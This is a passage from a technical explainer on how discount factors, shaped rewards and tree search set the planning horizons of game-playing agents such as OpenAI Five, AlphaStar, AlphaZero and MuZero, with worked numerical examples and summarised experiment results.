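Then the designers remove the payments and train a new agent. At the start, the bridge is worth 10 × 0.5⁹⁹, almost nothing, so the best policy is to sell. Finishing is better only for an agent that starts with nine or fewer planks left. A higher γ makes building worthwhile again.

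| Training | Value of building | Value of selling | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5, each plank pays 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | Build |
| γ = 0.5, only the bridge pays | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁹ | 0.02 | Sell |
| γ = 0.99, only the bridge pays | 3.7 | 0.02 | Build |

An observer would see the two builders take the same 100 actions, but they would act differently if they had been trained with another option. Suppose that option is a path that leads, after 20 steps without reward, to a ready-made bridge worth as much as the one they build. With γ = 0.99 and no plank rewards, the discounted value of the ready-made bridge is 8.3, so the best policy takes the path. With γ = 0.5 and plank rewards, it is only 0.00002, so the best policy keeps laying planks.

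If the designers stop the payments after training has finished, the first builder will carry on building, because its policy depends on what it observes and no longer changes with reward. If training continues after the payments stop, it may eventually learn to sell.

In the example, the designers supply the foresight. They know that planks lead to a bridge, and the rewards they set let an agent with a two-step horizon benefit from that knowledge. Similarly, OpenAI Five received an immediate reward for gold that might help only minutes later.

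Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, turned this substitution into a general method. They lower the discount factor from γ to a smaller value g and add (γ − g)·h(s′) to each reward, where h is a guess at the long-term value of the next state. If h is right and g is 0, the agent maximises r + γ·h(s′), the action's true long-term value, at every step, so it behaves optimally even with no foresight.

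The guess h need not be exact. In a corridor of ten cells, halving the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.45 made the best policy short-sighted. Cheng and colleagues recovered the original optimal policy, with the discount factor still at 0.45, by using the values of random play as h. Random play itself scored badly, but its values ranked the cells in a useful order. Using the short-sighted policy's values as h did not recover the optimal policy.

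The form of shaping that provably preserves the best policy instead adds γ·h(s′) − h(s) to each reward and leaves γ unchanged. Over an episode these additions cancel, apart from an amount fixed by the starting state, so they can't change which policy is best. A bridge-builder with γ = 0.5 and this shaping would still do best to sell. Such shaping may help an agent find the best policy for its horizon, but it is not a substitute for a longer horizon.

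### Why designers do not simply set γ to 1

Two recent lines of work show that removing γ has drawbacks even for designers who care about the total score, so it is more than a nuisance.

In the undiscounted combination lock built by Park and colleagues, the agent that bootstrapped after every step fitted its own training targets about as well as the agent that bootstrapped after every 64 steps. But its value estimates had much larger errors, which grew with the distance from the goal even though neighbouring estimates were consistent with each other. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

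In their robot tasks, enlarging the networks up to 35-fold, to 591 million parameters, was not enough either. Shortening the chain worked better, either by bootstrapping less often or by dividing the policy in two, so that one part chooses an intermediate goal and the other chooses the actions to reach it. SHARSA, which does both, was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, though no method mastered them all. These agents learned from fixed recordings, so the results may not carry over to agents such as OpenAI Five, which constantly generated new games.

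The other line of work replaces the discounted return with the average reward per step over an unlimited run. Delaying rewards by any fixed number of steps then doesn't change the average, and neither does a single reward, however large. This measure is better suited to tasks that never end than to games with a final result.

Discounting does, however, guarantee that each time an algorithm updates all its value estimates exactly, the largest error falls to at most γ times its previous size. Roger, Qian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* that without discounting, convergence depends on how quickly the environment "mixes", meaning how soon the agent's position stops depending on where it began. They therefore pull the learned policy towards a given policy that is known to mix well. A stronger pull can speed up learning but takes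 the result further from the best policy, so there is still a compromise between accuracy and ease of learning without a discount factor. In their experiments in small environments, a well-mixing policy helped most when narrow bottlenecks separated parts of the environment.

### Inferring goals from γ

A discount factor is good evidence of which delays training could bridge directly. If an action's only benefit comes ten discount horizons later, training gives that benefit less than 0.005% of its full weight, which is usually too small to stand out from errors in the value estimates. If an agent still takes such actions reliably, it probably learned them from an earlier reward that accompanied them, from human examples, or in situations where the benefit came sooner.

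The discount factor, γ, is much weaker evidence about what the agent wants. After training, γ plays no part in how a model-free policy chooses its actions. The network rewarded for each plank it adds to the bridge might represent only the next plank, or it might represent the finished bridge as a goal. Both would earn the same reward, so neither the reward nor γ determines which one training produces. Telling them apart requires testing the network in new situations or examining its internals.

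A high γ doesn't imply a long plan either. Khetarpal and colleagues cite a classic result by the mathematician David Blackwell that every finite environment has a discount factor above which the same policy remains optimal. In the bridge example without plank payments, that point is about 0.94, so agents with γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.9999 should behave identically. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, shows that even with a perfect model, the limits on how much an agent loses by looking less far ahead depend on how the environment's rewards and transitions are arranged. A γ of 0.9999 allows training to reward long-range plans, but an agent will learn them only if the task requires them and the learning algorithm can find them.

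## What horizons were OpenAI Five and AlphaStar trained with?

Published figures for OpenAI Five's horizon range from 46 seconds to 14 minutes. They come from different training runs, and some are half-lives while others are discount horizons. AlphaStar was trained with no discount on the result of the game, so its horizon was the length of a match, about ten minutes.

### The figures for OpenAI Five

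The oldest figures for OpenAI Five date from June 2018, when it had just begun to beat amateur teams. OpenAI (2018) reported raising γ during training from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes. For comparison, it gave the longest half-life in the paper that introduced PPO as half a second. The OpenAI Five figures describe the system as of 6 June, a predecessor of the version that beat the world champions, which was trained from 30 June 2018 to April 2019.

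For the champion run, Berner and colleagues give discount horizons rather than half-lives. They raised the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds (14 minutes). At 0.133 seconds a step, 840 seconds is 6,300 steps, so γ was 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984, and the half-life was 9.7 minutes. Comparing the "five minutes" of 2018 with 14 minutes exaggerates the change, because the 2018 figure is a half-life and corresponds to a discount horizon of 7.4 minutes.

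The team later trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch to find out what the final code could do by itself. During the ten months of the champion run, they had changed the game version, the network or its inputs more than twenty times without starting again. Rerun's horizon was 180 seconds for about the first 20 days and 360 seconds after that. Its training took two months and about a fifth of the champion run's computation, and it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

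The table's last two columns show the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps if it comes 5 or 45 minutes later. The last row is for the small-scale agent that received only the win-or-lose reward.

| Run | γ | Discount horizon | Half-life | 5 minutes away | 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 run, start | 0.998 | 67 s | 46 s | 1% | under 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Early 2018 run, later | 0.9997 | 7.4 min | 5.1 min | 51% | 0.2% |
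| Champion run, start | 0.9978 | 60 s | 42 s | 0.7% | under 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Champion run, end | 0.99984 | 14 min | 9.7 min | 70% | 4% |
| Rerun, start | 0.9993 | 3 min | 2.1 min | 19% | 3 in 10 million |
| Rerun, end | 0.9996 | 6 min | 4.2 min | 43% | 0.06% |
| Win-or-lose run | 0.99996 | 1 hour | 42 min | 92% | 47% |

A typical game lasts about 45 minutes, but the two games against the world champions took 38 and 21 minutes. At the start of games that long, the final discount factor gives a win at the end 6% and 23% of its full weight, respectively. This weight increases as the game goes on.

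### Did the longer horizon make OpenAI Five better?

Berner and colleagues tested this by taking a trained agent with a 180-second horizon and continuing its training several times, each time with a different horizon. They started from a skilled agent because they did not expect a beginner to plan far ahead. One copy kept the 180-second horizon as a control. They then measured how often each copy beat the original agent. The win rate rose with the horizon up to the longest settings they tried, between 6 and 12 minutes, although the gains shrank towards the end of that range.

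They conclude that training could assign credit correctly over those periods. The control makes this fairly convincing because it rules out longer training as the only reason the agents improved. But the result doesn't show that any agent carried out a 12-minute plan. A higher γ also makes a win several minutes away count for more relative to gold now, so an agent may win more often simply because the quantity it maximises is closer to winning. To do that, it only needs to learn which positions tend to lead to victory.

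The champion run's last horizon increase, from 360 to 840 seconds, seems to have mattered little. Berner and colleagues list it among the changes that were "ultimately not important", since Rerun succeeded without it. But Rerun is weaker evidence than the experiment because it differed from OpenAI Five in much more than its horizon, having the final game version, network and inputs from its first day. The team also expected that Rerun would have kept improving, partly because its horizon had not yet reached the planned 840 seconds. The two results are compatible if most of the benefit comes from the first few additional minutes.

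Rerun had already reached a rating of 232 with a horizon of three minutes when the team lengthened the horizon. By comparison, a hand-written program that can beat beginners was rated about 105, and the version that beat the world champions was rated 254. The gap between Rerun and that version was still large, since a difference of 8.3 points means that the stronger side wins about 80% of games.

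### How credit crosses several minutes

A discount horizon of 14 minutes determines how much a reward that far away should count, but the training algorithm still has to connect that reward with earlier actions. OpenAI Five's training data arrived in 34-second segments, so the algorithm never processed close to 14 minutes of play at once. Within a segment, the setting λ = 0.95 meant that actual rewards counted directly for only about 20 steps, or 2.7 seconds. Training relied on the value function to estimate later rewards.

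Suppose winning a fight allows a team to destroy an important enemy building six minutes later. That is 2,700 steps, about 135 times the span over which real rewards count directly. Bootstrapping can carry the value of the building back to the fight, as in the three-cell corridor, but a neural network doesn't have to learn every link separately. A team with more gold and stronger heroes is well placed at many stages of the game, so what the network learns about such a lead near the end can also raise its estimates for earlier positions.

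Berner and colleagues used a similar chain to train another output, which predicts the winner. If a segment included the end of the game, they trained this output on the real result; otherwise, they trained it on the network's own prediction at the end of the segment. They judged the resulting probabilities reasonably accurate, although most segments contained no information about who won. This suggests that a chain of estimates can carry information back through a whole game of Dota 2.

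The network's memory was trained over an even shorter span. OpenAI Five used an LSTM, a type of network that passes an internal state from each step to the next and can retain information for a whole match. In training, though, the algorithm traced errors back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds. If the network recorded where an enemy hero had gone and this first became useful a minute later, no gradient connected the benefit to the recording. The 14-minute horizon therefore didn't directly train the memory to hold information for minutes. The network could still learn to do so indirectly, because information that helps in the next two seconds often stays useful for longer, and small added networks predicted some later events from the LSTM's state.

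### What the reward and the scripts supplied

The shaped reward shortened the delays between actions and rewards that the value function had to account for. The table lists the main reward terms. "Team" rewards go to all five heroes, and "solo" rewards go to the hero responsible.

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on its position | Team |
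| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Damaging the enemy's main building | up to 5, by share of health | Team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | Solo |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | Solo |
| Change in own health | 2 for the full range | Solo |
| Dying | −1 | Solo |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6, to offset part of the large gold and experience reward | Solo |

OpenAI then adjusted these amounts in three ways. It subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's, so that one side could gain only at the other's expense. A setting called team spirit, which rose from 0.3 to 1 during the champion run, determined how much of their rewards the heroes shared. Finally, all rewards except the one for winning shrank by 40% every ten minutes of the game.

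The last adjustment compensates for the fact that heroes become much stronger and collect far more late in the game. It also works like a second discount. γ reduces the weight of a unit of gold ten minutes from now to 49%, and the adjustment cuts that by a further 40%, to 29%. At the end of the champion run, the combined discount horizon for a fixed amount of gold was about eight minutes, and only the win reward had the full 14-minute horizon.

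At the start of a 45-minute game, that win reward is worth only 5 × 4% = 0.2, as much as 33 gold before the adjustments for sharing and for the opponents' rewards. With Rerun's first setting, it is worth less than a thousandth of one gold. Early in the game, nearly all the discounted reward therefore came from intermediate events that the designers had chosen because they usually lead to victory, like the payments for individual planks in the bridge example.

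These intermediate rewards sometimes encouraged poor strategies. At one stage, all five heroes tended to group together in one of the three lanes (the paths between the bases) and fight whoever came. Berner and colleagues describe this as a trap in which the short-term reward was higher but the team lost the resources of the other two lanes. They responded by randomly assigning heroes to lanes in training and subtracting 0.15 from a hero's reward for every second it spent in the wrong one. A later small-scale comparison suggested that the penalty may not have been necessary. Still, because the designers tried to correct this short-sighted habit through the reward, its absence in the final agent is not clear evidence of foresight.

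The team found another gap between the reward and winning by accident. While investigating a fault, a team member set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero, and the modified agent won about 55% of its games against the original. Its shaped reward was about the same as before, which the team thinks is why training had missed this improvement.

Hand-written rules made some of OpenAI Five's longest-term decisions in Dota 2. They set the order in which heroes bought items and improved their abilities, chose which items to keep ready for use, and controlled the courier that delivers purchases. Choosing a series of purchases means deciding early what a hero should be able to do much later, so a match in which OpenAI Five saves up for an expensive item is not evidence of the network's foresight. The network did have to learn to play well with the items it received.

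OpenAI also trained agents on wins and losses alone, without a shaped reward. The one that played the full game had a one-hour discount horizon, so a win kept almost half its weight even at the start of a 45-minute game. The agent still played less effectively early on than near the end. Discounting alone is unlikely to explain this, and the difficulty of passing accurate estimates back through 20,000 steps is a more plausible cause. In the simpler game with one hero on each side, training on wins and losses alone was about ten times slower than training with a shaped reward. That agent reached the level of semi-professional players, with a rating of 70, compared with 90 for the best agent with a shaped reward.

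### AlphaStar's undiscounted reward

AlphaStar received a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Vinyals and colleagues used this reward "without a discount" (γ = 1) because they wanted it to reflect the true goal of winning. A win therefore counts in full even for actions taken in the first second of the game.

Measured in minutes, this difference from OpenAI Five is smaller than it looks. AlphaStar's matches lasted about ten minutes, and removing the discount could not extend its horizon beyond the match, because no reward came afterwards. At the end of the champion run, OpenAI Five's discount factor still gave a reward ten minutes away 49% of its full weight. AlphaStar chose how long to wait before observing the game again, 0.37 seconds on average, so a match involved roughly 1,600 decisions.

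AlphaStar also depended on bootstrapping to connect early decisions with the result, and better value estimates greatly improved its win rate in one experiment. Vinyals and colleagues trained agents against a fixed set of opponents, using the same reward and discount but changing whether the value function could see the opponent's side of the game during training. The agent won 82% of its games on average when the value function had this information and 22% when it did not.

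### Where AlphaStar's strategies came from

Human games influenced AlphaStar's training at every stage, so it did not learn its long-range strategies from wins and losses alone, even though its reward function did not reward resources or buildings as such.

AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games played by people in the top 22% of the rankings. The researchers then refined the imitation on 16,000 games won by very strong players. Throughout the reinforcement learning that followed, they penalized the agent for departing from the imitated policy.

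The main agents also received pseudo-rewards, which were extra rewards for following a strategy from a human game. Vinyals and colleagues summarised each strategy as the first 20 buildings and units that the player made, in order, and a list of everything that the player built or used during the game. An agent given one of these summaries as a target received more reward the closer its choices came to it. For the opening, closeness depended on how many changes would turn the agent's order into the human's. Each type of pseudo-reward was active a quarter of the time. AlphaStar sometimes trained without any target, and it played its ranked matches against people without one.

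Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of human data by training several versions of AlphaStar on one map with one pairing of StarCraft's factions. On the rating scale in the table, a program that never acts scores 0, the game's easiest built-in opponent scores 418, and its "Elite" opponent scores 603.

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation without reinforcement learning | 936 |
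| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitated policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with target strategies from human games | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human data had the same undiscounted reward for winning, but it ended up weaker than the easiest built-in opponent. More training might have helped, since these runs were much smaller than the main one.

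Reinforcement learning raised the full AlphaStar agent's ranking far above what imitation alone had achieved, and the mix of units that the agents built changed during training. It is hard to tell which part of its play improved. Better control of units in a fight helps within seconds and could account for many additional wins. AlphaStar might have learned from the reward to make a well-timed expansion that helps eight minutes later, but it could also have copied the expansion during imitation, kept it because of the penalty, or learned it because a pseudo-reward directly rewarded it. Training can also improve the choice between human openings without any long-term planning, simply by making the openings that win more often more likely.

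A strategy that was absent from the human games and helped only after several minutes would be much better evidence of the reward's influence. OpenAI Five is easier to interpret in this respect because it did not learn from human games, which the team used only to vary the items that heroes bought in training. But its designers built their knowledge into the shaped reward and the scripts, so neither agent shows what a distant win-or-lose reward can achieve by itself at full scale.

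### Other game agents

Most other well-known game agents have far shorter discount horizons than OpenAI Five. The times in the table are for Atari games at 15 decisions a second, unless another game is listed.

| Agent | γ | Discount horizon in steps | Discount horizon in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 0.99 | 100 | 6.7 s |
| R2D2 | 0.997 | 333 | 22 s |
| MuZero, Atari | 0.997 | 333 | 22 s |
| Agent57 | 0.99 to 0.9999 | 100 to 10,000 | 6.7 s to 11 min |
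| DreamerV3 | 1 − 1/333 | 333 | 17 s in Minecraft |
| ResDreamer | 1 − 1/333 | 333 | depends on the game |
| AlphaZero; MuZero, board games | 1 | no limit | the whole game |

*Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, by Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, introduced R2D2, a model-free Atari agent with a memory. Schrittwieser and colleagues adopted R2D2's discount factor for MuZero on Atari, even though MuZero also searches before it acts. They used no discount for board games, as in AlphaZero.

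Longer horizons do not always produce better play. IMPALA is an actor-critic agent that learns from many copies of a game at once. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares IMPALA's Atari results under four discount factors, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%. The median score was 192% with γ = 0.99, rose to 257% with 0.995, then fell to 211% with 0.998 and 153% with 0.999. The best of these discount factors, 0.995, gives a horizon of about 13 seconds, although Atari games can last many minutes.

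The best setting also varies between games. *Agent57* (2020) presents an agent that learns 32 policies, each with its own discount factor and exploration bonus. A separate algorithm selects one for each episode based on their past scores. In the skiing game, which requires long-term credit assignment, the algorithm soon settled on a high discount factor. In several other games, it began with low values and moved to higher ones during training. This fits the theory that an agent can use a longer horizon once it has more data.

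Experiments with R2D2 show why a single high discount factor would not have been enough. Raising it to 0.9999 improved the agent's score in Skiing from about −10,800 to −4,600, close to the human score of −4,300, but reduced its score in Solaris, a space game, from about 52,500 to 14,800. A longer horizon also requires more experience. Agent57 passed the human score in 51 of 57 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion to pass it in Skiing.

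DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined sequences of 15 steps. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), it was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data or a specially designed series of easier tasks. Collecting a diamond requires 12 items in sequence and takes experienced people about 20 minutes. DreamerV3's discount horizon covers only about 17 seconds of play, and its imagined sequences cover less than one second. It can still learn the task because it is rewarded for items along the way, but at a human pace at least one item must take 100 seconds or more, about six discount horizons.

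The default has changed little since then. *Self-supervised Hierarchical Visual Reasoning with World Model* (2026) reports that ResDreamer, an agent based on DreamerV3's code, keeps the 333-step discount horizon and the 15-step imagined sequences.

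## How do AlphaZero and MuZero search ahead, and what does the search add?

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar chose actions directly from the output of a policy network. AlphaZero and MuZero also have a network that suggests moves and estimates values, but before each move they use Monte Carlo tree search to run it on many possible future positions. Older versions of this search evaluated a position by playing random moves from it, whereas AlphaZero and MuZero use a learned value function.

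### One round of the search

The search builds a tree whose root is the current position. Each branch is a move, and each node is the position it leads to. For every move a from a position s, the program stores three numbers:

- P(s, a), the prior, is the probability that the policy network gives the move.
- N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move.
- Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through it.

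Each round, or simulation, adds one position to the tree. Suppose a player can choose between moves A, B and C, and the program has run nine simulations. Values range from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 6 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 1.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.68 |

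**Selection.** Starting at the root, the program follows the move with the highest score under a rule known as pUCT:

score(a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N_total / (1 + N(s, a))

N_total is the total number of visits to all moves from s. The second part of the formula is a bonus for moves that have a high probability under the policy network but few visits so far. Schrittwieser and colleagues set c to 1.25 + ln((N_total + 19,653)/19,652), which stays close to 1.25 until the search has run thousands of simulations. The bonus for B is 1.25 × 0.3 × √9 / 3 = 0.375, and B has the highest score.

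The opponent now has two possible replies, X and Y, each with a prior of 0.5. The program has tried X once and found a position worth 0.8 to the player, so 0.2 to the opponent. X therefore scores 0.2 + 1.25 × 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.51. Y has no visits and starts with an average value of 0, so it scores 1.25 × 0.5 × 1/1 = 0.63. The program follows Y because it has the higher score.

**Expansion and evaluation.** Y leads to a position that is not yet in the tree, so the program adds it and runs the network on it. The network outputs a value for the position and probabilities for the next moves, which become the moves' priors. Say the value is 0.2 for the player, which makes Y a strong reply.

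**Backup.** The program takes the new value back along the path and updates the averages. B's average falls from 0.65 to (2 × 0.65 + 0.2)/3 = 0.50. In the next simulation, A scores 0.83 and B scores 0.80, so the search switches to A.

B looked promising at first because the network rated the position after B at 0.5 and the position after X at 0.8. One more simulation found Y, a better reply for the opponent, which lowered B's average. If the search continued, it would visit Y more often than X, and B's average would fall further. As the number of simulations grows without limit, the averages approach the values under best play by both sides.

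In a match, AlphaZero plays the move its search visited most. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average value, which may be based on only one or two lucky evaluations.

### How selective the search is

AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training, which took 40 milliseconds in chess. In its 2017 match against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, it had a minute per move and examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero still won 28 of the 100 games and drew the rest. Silver and colleagues attribute this to the network, which concentrates the search on the most promising moves.

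A selective search can also miss a good move. Suppose the policy network gives the best move a probability of only 0.001, while the alternatives have values of about 0.5 in the search. After 800 simulations, the best move's bonus is only 0.04, so the search has never tried it. The bonus passes 0.5 after roughly 50,000 simulations. AlphaZero could run that many in under a second during a match, but it never did in training. Silver and colleagues added random noise to the network's probabilities at the root to ensure that training explored unlikely moves.

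### How search results train the network

The search usually recommends a better move than the policy network would alone, so AlphaZero uses its results as training targets. If the search in the example stopped after ten simulations, A would have 60% of the visits, B 30% and C 10%. The priors were 50%, 30% and 20%. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the visit percentages, and its value estimate towards the result of the game. The quantity it reduces is

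loss = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) · ln p(a) + k·‖θ‖²

Here z is the result (+1, 0 or −1), v is the value estimate, π(a) is move a's share of the visits, and p(a) is the network's probability for that move. The middle term is smallest when the network's probabilities match the visit shares. In the example, training can reduce it from 0.94 to 0.90. The last term penalizes large network parameters.

The next search starts with better priors and values, so the same number of simulations can achieve more. Suppose a sequence of three moves wins a piece, and at first only the search finds it. After training on many similar searches, the policy network suggests the first move immediately. The search can then use its simulations to explore what happens after the piece is captured. Experiments on chess networks playing without search can address the separate question of whether the network has also learned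 to look ahead internally.

AlphaZero repeated this process over 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. It used the same algorithm, including its look-ahead, for all three games but trained a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the network trained for chess cannot play Go well, so each trained agent can use its look-ahead in only one game.

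### How a shallow tree can take account of the whole game

AlphaZero's effective horizon is the whole game, even when its search tree is shallow, because its value function estimates the final result with no discount. If the search stops ten moves ahead in a game with 70 moves left, the value function estimates how the remaining 60 will turn out, and a win at move 70 counts as much as a win at move 11.

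Suppose AlphaZero gives up a pawn and wins 40 moves later through the resulting attack. Its search may have covered only the next ten moves, ending in a position where AlphaZero is a pawn down but has active pieces. If such positions usually led to wins in training, the value function rates this one highly and the search favours the sacrifice. Neither the search tree nor the network need have contained the last 30 moves, so the win does not show that AlphaZero planned 40 moves ahead.

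Tree search and the value function have different weaknesses. The search examines continuations from the current position, so it can show that an unusual detail ruins an otherwise good idea, but only if the problem appears within the search depth. The value function estimates how the rest of the game will go, but it generalises from earlier games and can misjudge a position that looks like those it learned from but differs in an important way.

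When AlphaZero's search reaches the end of a game, it uses the actual result, determined by the rules, instead of the network's estimate. The search can therefore correct the value function with certainty when checkmate is close. AlphaZero, like AlphaStar, counts nothing after the end of the game.

### MuZero's three learned functions

Where AlphaZero uses the rules of the game, MuZero uses its learned model. Schrittwieser and colleagues divide the network into three functions:

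- The representation function turns recent observations, such as the last 32 Atari frames, into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value.

MuZero searches by computing a hidden state for the current situation and then applying the dynamics function to one imagined action after another. It checks which moves are legal only at the root. Further down the tree, it relies on having learned to give illegal moves very low probabilities. It also cannot recognise the end of a game inside the tree, so the search can continue past that point, and the network has to learn to keep predicting the same result.

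In training, MuZero computes the hidden state at the start of a stretch of recorded play, then applies the dynamics function to the next five actions the agent took. At each step, it compares the predicted reward with the reward received, the predicted policy with the share of search visits each action received at that point, and the predicted value with a target based on later results. For board games, that target is the final result. For Atari, it is the rewards from the next ten steps plus the value that the search estimated after them, so the search improves the value targets as well as the policy targets.

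MuZero trains its model to predict rewards, values and good actions, not to reproduce the screen or the board. Many earlier models predicted future images, but this uses much of a network's capacity on details that don't affect the score, and searching through predicted images takes a lot of computation. If a racing game shows clouds moving across the sky, for example, a model that predicts images has to predict the clouds too, while MuZero's hidden state can leave them out. Two situations that look quite different can even have the same hidden state if they lead to the same rewards, values and good actions.

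This makes it risky to call MuZero's model a model of the world. Training favors representing something only if doing so improves the model's predictions of rewards, values or policies in the situations it has encountered.

### How far MuZero's search reaches in Atari

In Atari, where MuZero's discount factor is 0.997, a simulation that ends after l steps sends back this estimate of the return:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + … + γ^(l−1)·r_l + γ^l·v

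The rewards come from the dynamics function, and v is the value of the last hidden state. If the game gives the same reward at every step, the predicted rewards along a ten-step path make up 3% of the total and v makes up the other 97%.

MuZero ran 50 simulations per decision in Atari. Each simulation adds at most one node, so the search could reach at most 50 steps ahead, or 3.3 seconds, and only by following a single line of play. The discount horizon was 22 seconds. Even with a 50-step path, the value function would have to estimate 86% of the return in this example.

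If the value function largely determines how far MuZero looks ahead, search should help little in a game that needs a longer discount horizon. The results for Skiing fit this. MuZero scored about −30,000, compared with −17,100 for random play and −4,300 for a human, although it had the best score among the compared players in 37 of the 57 Atari games. R2D2 came close to the human score with a higher discount factor and no search. However, the two results come from different experiments and do not isolate the effect of the discount factor.

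### Removing the search from parts of MuZero

Search can improve MuZero by supplying better training targets, by choosing better moves in the training games, and by choosing better moves when the trained agent plays. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these effects by training versions of MuZero that used search for only some of these purposes.

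They chose eight tasks. Ms. Pacman and Hero are Atari games, and Minipacman is a simplified Pacman with a new maze in each episode. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make it unsolvable. The others were Go on a small 9×9 board and three simulated control problems: swinging up a double pendulum (Acrobot), making a cheetah-like body run and making a humanoid stand up. For Go they set the discount factor to −1, which keeps the result at full weight but reverses its sign after every move, since a good position for one player is bad for the other.

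The scores in the table run from 0 for an untrained network to 100 for the full MuZero, and those for individual tasks are rounded. All the versions shown play without search after training.

| Task | Search for targets only | Search for training moves only | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 92 | 109 | 100 |
| Minipacman | 68 | 105 | 97 |
| Cheetah | 89 | 76 | 95 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46 | 58 | 92 |
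| Sokoban | 69 | 0 | 88 |
| Humanoid | 77 | 86 | 88 |
| 9×9 Go | 49 | 35 | 56 |
| Acrobot | 0 | 28 | 33 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

Another version, which looked only one step ahead for its targets and never used search to choose moves, had a median score of 46.7. Most of the improvement from 46.7 to 100 therefore came from search during training, but some may have come from training the model to predict five steps instead of one.

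The results behind these medians differ widely between tasks. In Sokoban, using search only to choose training moves achieved nothing, while using it only for targets achieved 69% of the full score. The pattern was reversed in Acrobot, where the agent earns a reward only when the pendulum is nearly upright, so it may first need search to find experience worth learning from.

Search after training raised the median by only about ten points, but it helped a lot in two tasks. The Acrobot score rose from 203 to 620, and the share of Go games won against Pachi, a program that plays like a strong amateur, rose from 40% to 72%. The share of Sokoban puzzles solved rose from 85% to 97%, and the Hero score did not improve.

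Schrittwieser and colleagues had similarly found that longer searches helped MuZero more in Go than in Atari. In Go, it kept getting stronger as searches grew longer, even at 10 seconds per move, compared with 0.1 seconds in training. In Atari, its average score stopped improving at about 100 simulations, and it played well even when it chose moves from the policy network alone. By the end of training, the network seems to have learned most of what search could add in Atari, but much less of it in Go.

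### How deep the search has to be

Hamrick and colleagues also limited the search depth during training to one, two, three or five steps, then tested the policy network by itself. In most tasks, depth made little difference. A depth of two was enough for reasonable performance even in Sokoban and 9×9 Go, which seem to demand careful calculation.

Training makes this less surprising, because each search can use estimates that earlier searches improved. As with bootstrapping in the three-cell corridor, information about a distant reward can then move back much further than any single search reaches. The difference is that the search compares several actions before it passes a value back.

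Deeper search still helped in some tasks. The correlation between depth and performance was 0.96 in Go, 0.59 in Sokoban, 0.55 in Acrobot and 0.52 in Ms. Pacman. In Minipacman it was −0.88, so deeper searches made the agent worse. The ghosts in Minipacman move partly at random, but MuZero's model predicts a single future for each sequence of actions. This may be why its longer predictions were unreliable, though Hamrick and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

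A simpler version of the search applied the pUCT rule only at the root and sampled all later moves from the policy network's probabilities. This made no detectable difference in seven tasks but worsened performance in Go. In those seven tasks, it seems to be enough to compare the available actions by simulating how the agent would normally continue after each one. In Go, the search also has to find better moves deeper in the tree, including strong replies by the opponent.

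Strong play by an agent with search is therefore not evidence of deep search. An agent trained with two-step trees can carry out much longer action sequences because its policy and value functions retain what earlier searches found.

### Why searching everywhere can make play worse

Hamrick and colleagues tested whether an agent with a good value function benefits from examining every option. They replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which examines all moves at one depth before going deeper. Their version ignored the policy network and chose the action leading to the highest value found. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the true simulator, which gave the correct result of each action.

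The remaining source of error was the value function. It had been trained mostly on situations that the agent's own policy produced, so it could be badly wrong about the results of actions the agent almost never took. Breadth-first search examined those actions too and picked the one with the highest estimate. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0.5, but the value function is wrong by up to 0.2 in either direction. The highest estimate may be close to 0.7, and the search will choose the action whose value is most overestimated.

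Monte Carlo tree search reduces this problem in two ways. The priors keep most simulations close to the agent's usual behaviour, where the value function is more accurate. The backup also averages many values, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. The standard chess method instead passes the best value up the tree at each level, which can carry the largest error to the root. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging is one reason AlphaZero could successfully combine a neural network with search.

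MuZero's learned model has the same weakness with unfamiliar actions. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 30 agents on balancing a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 on landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. It then gave each agent's model a sequence of actions and compared the total reward the model predicted with the reward those actions earned in the real environment.

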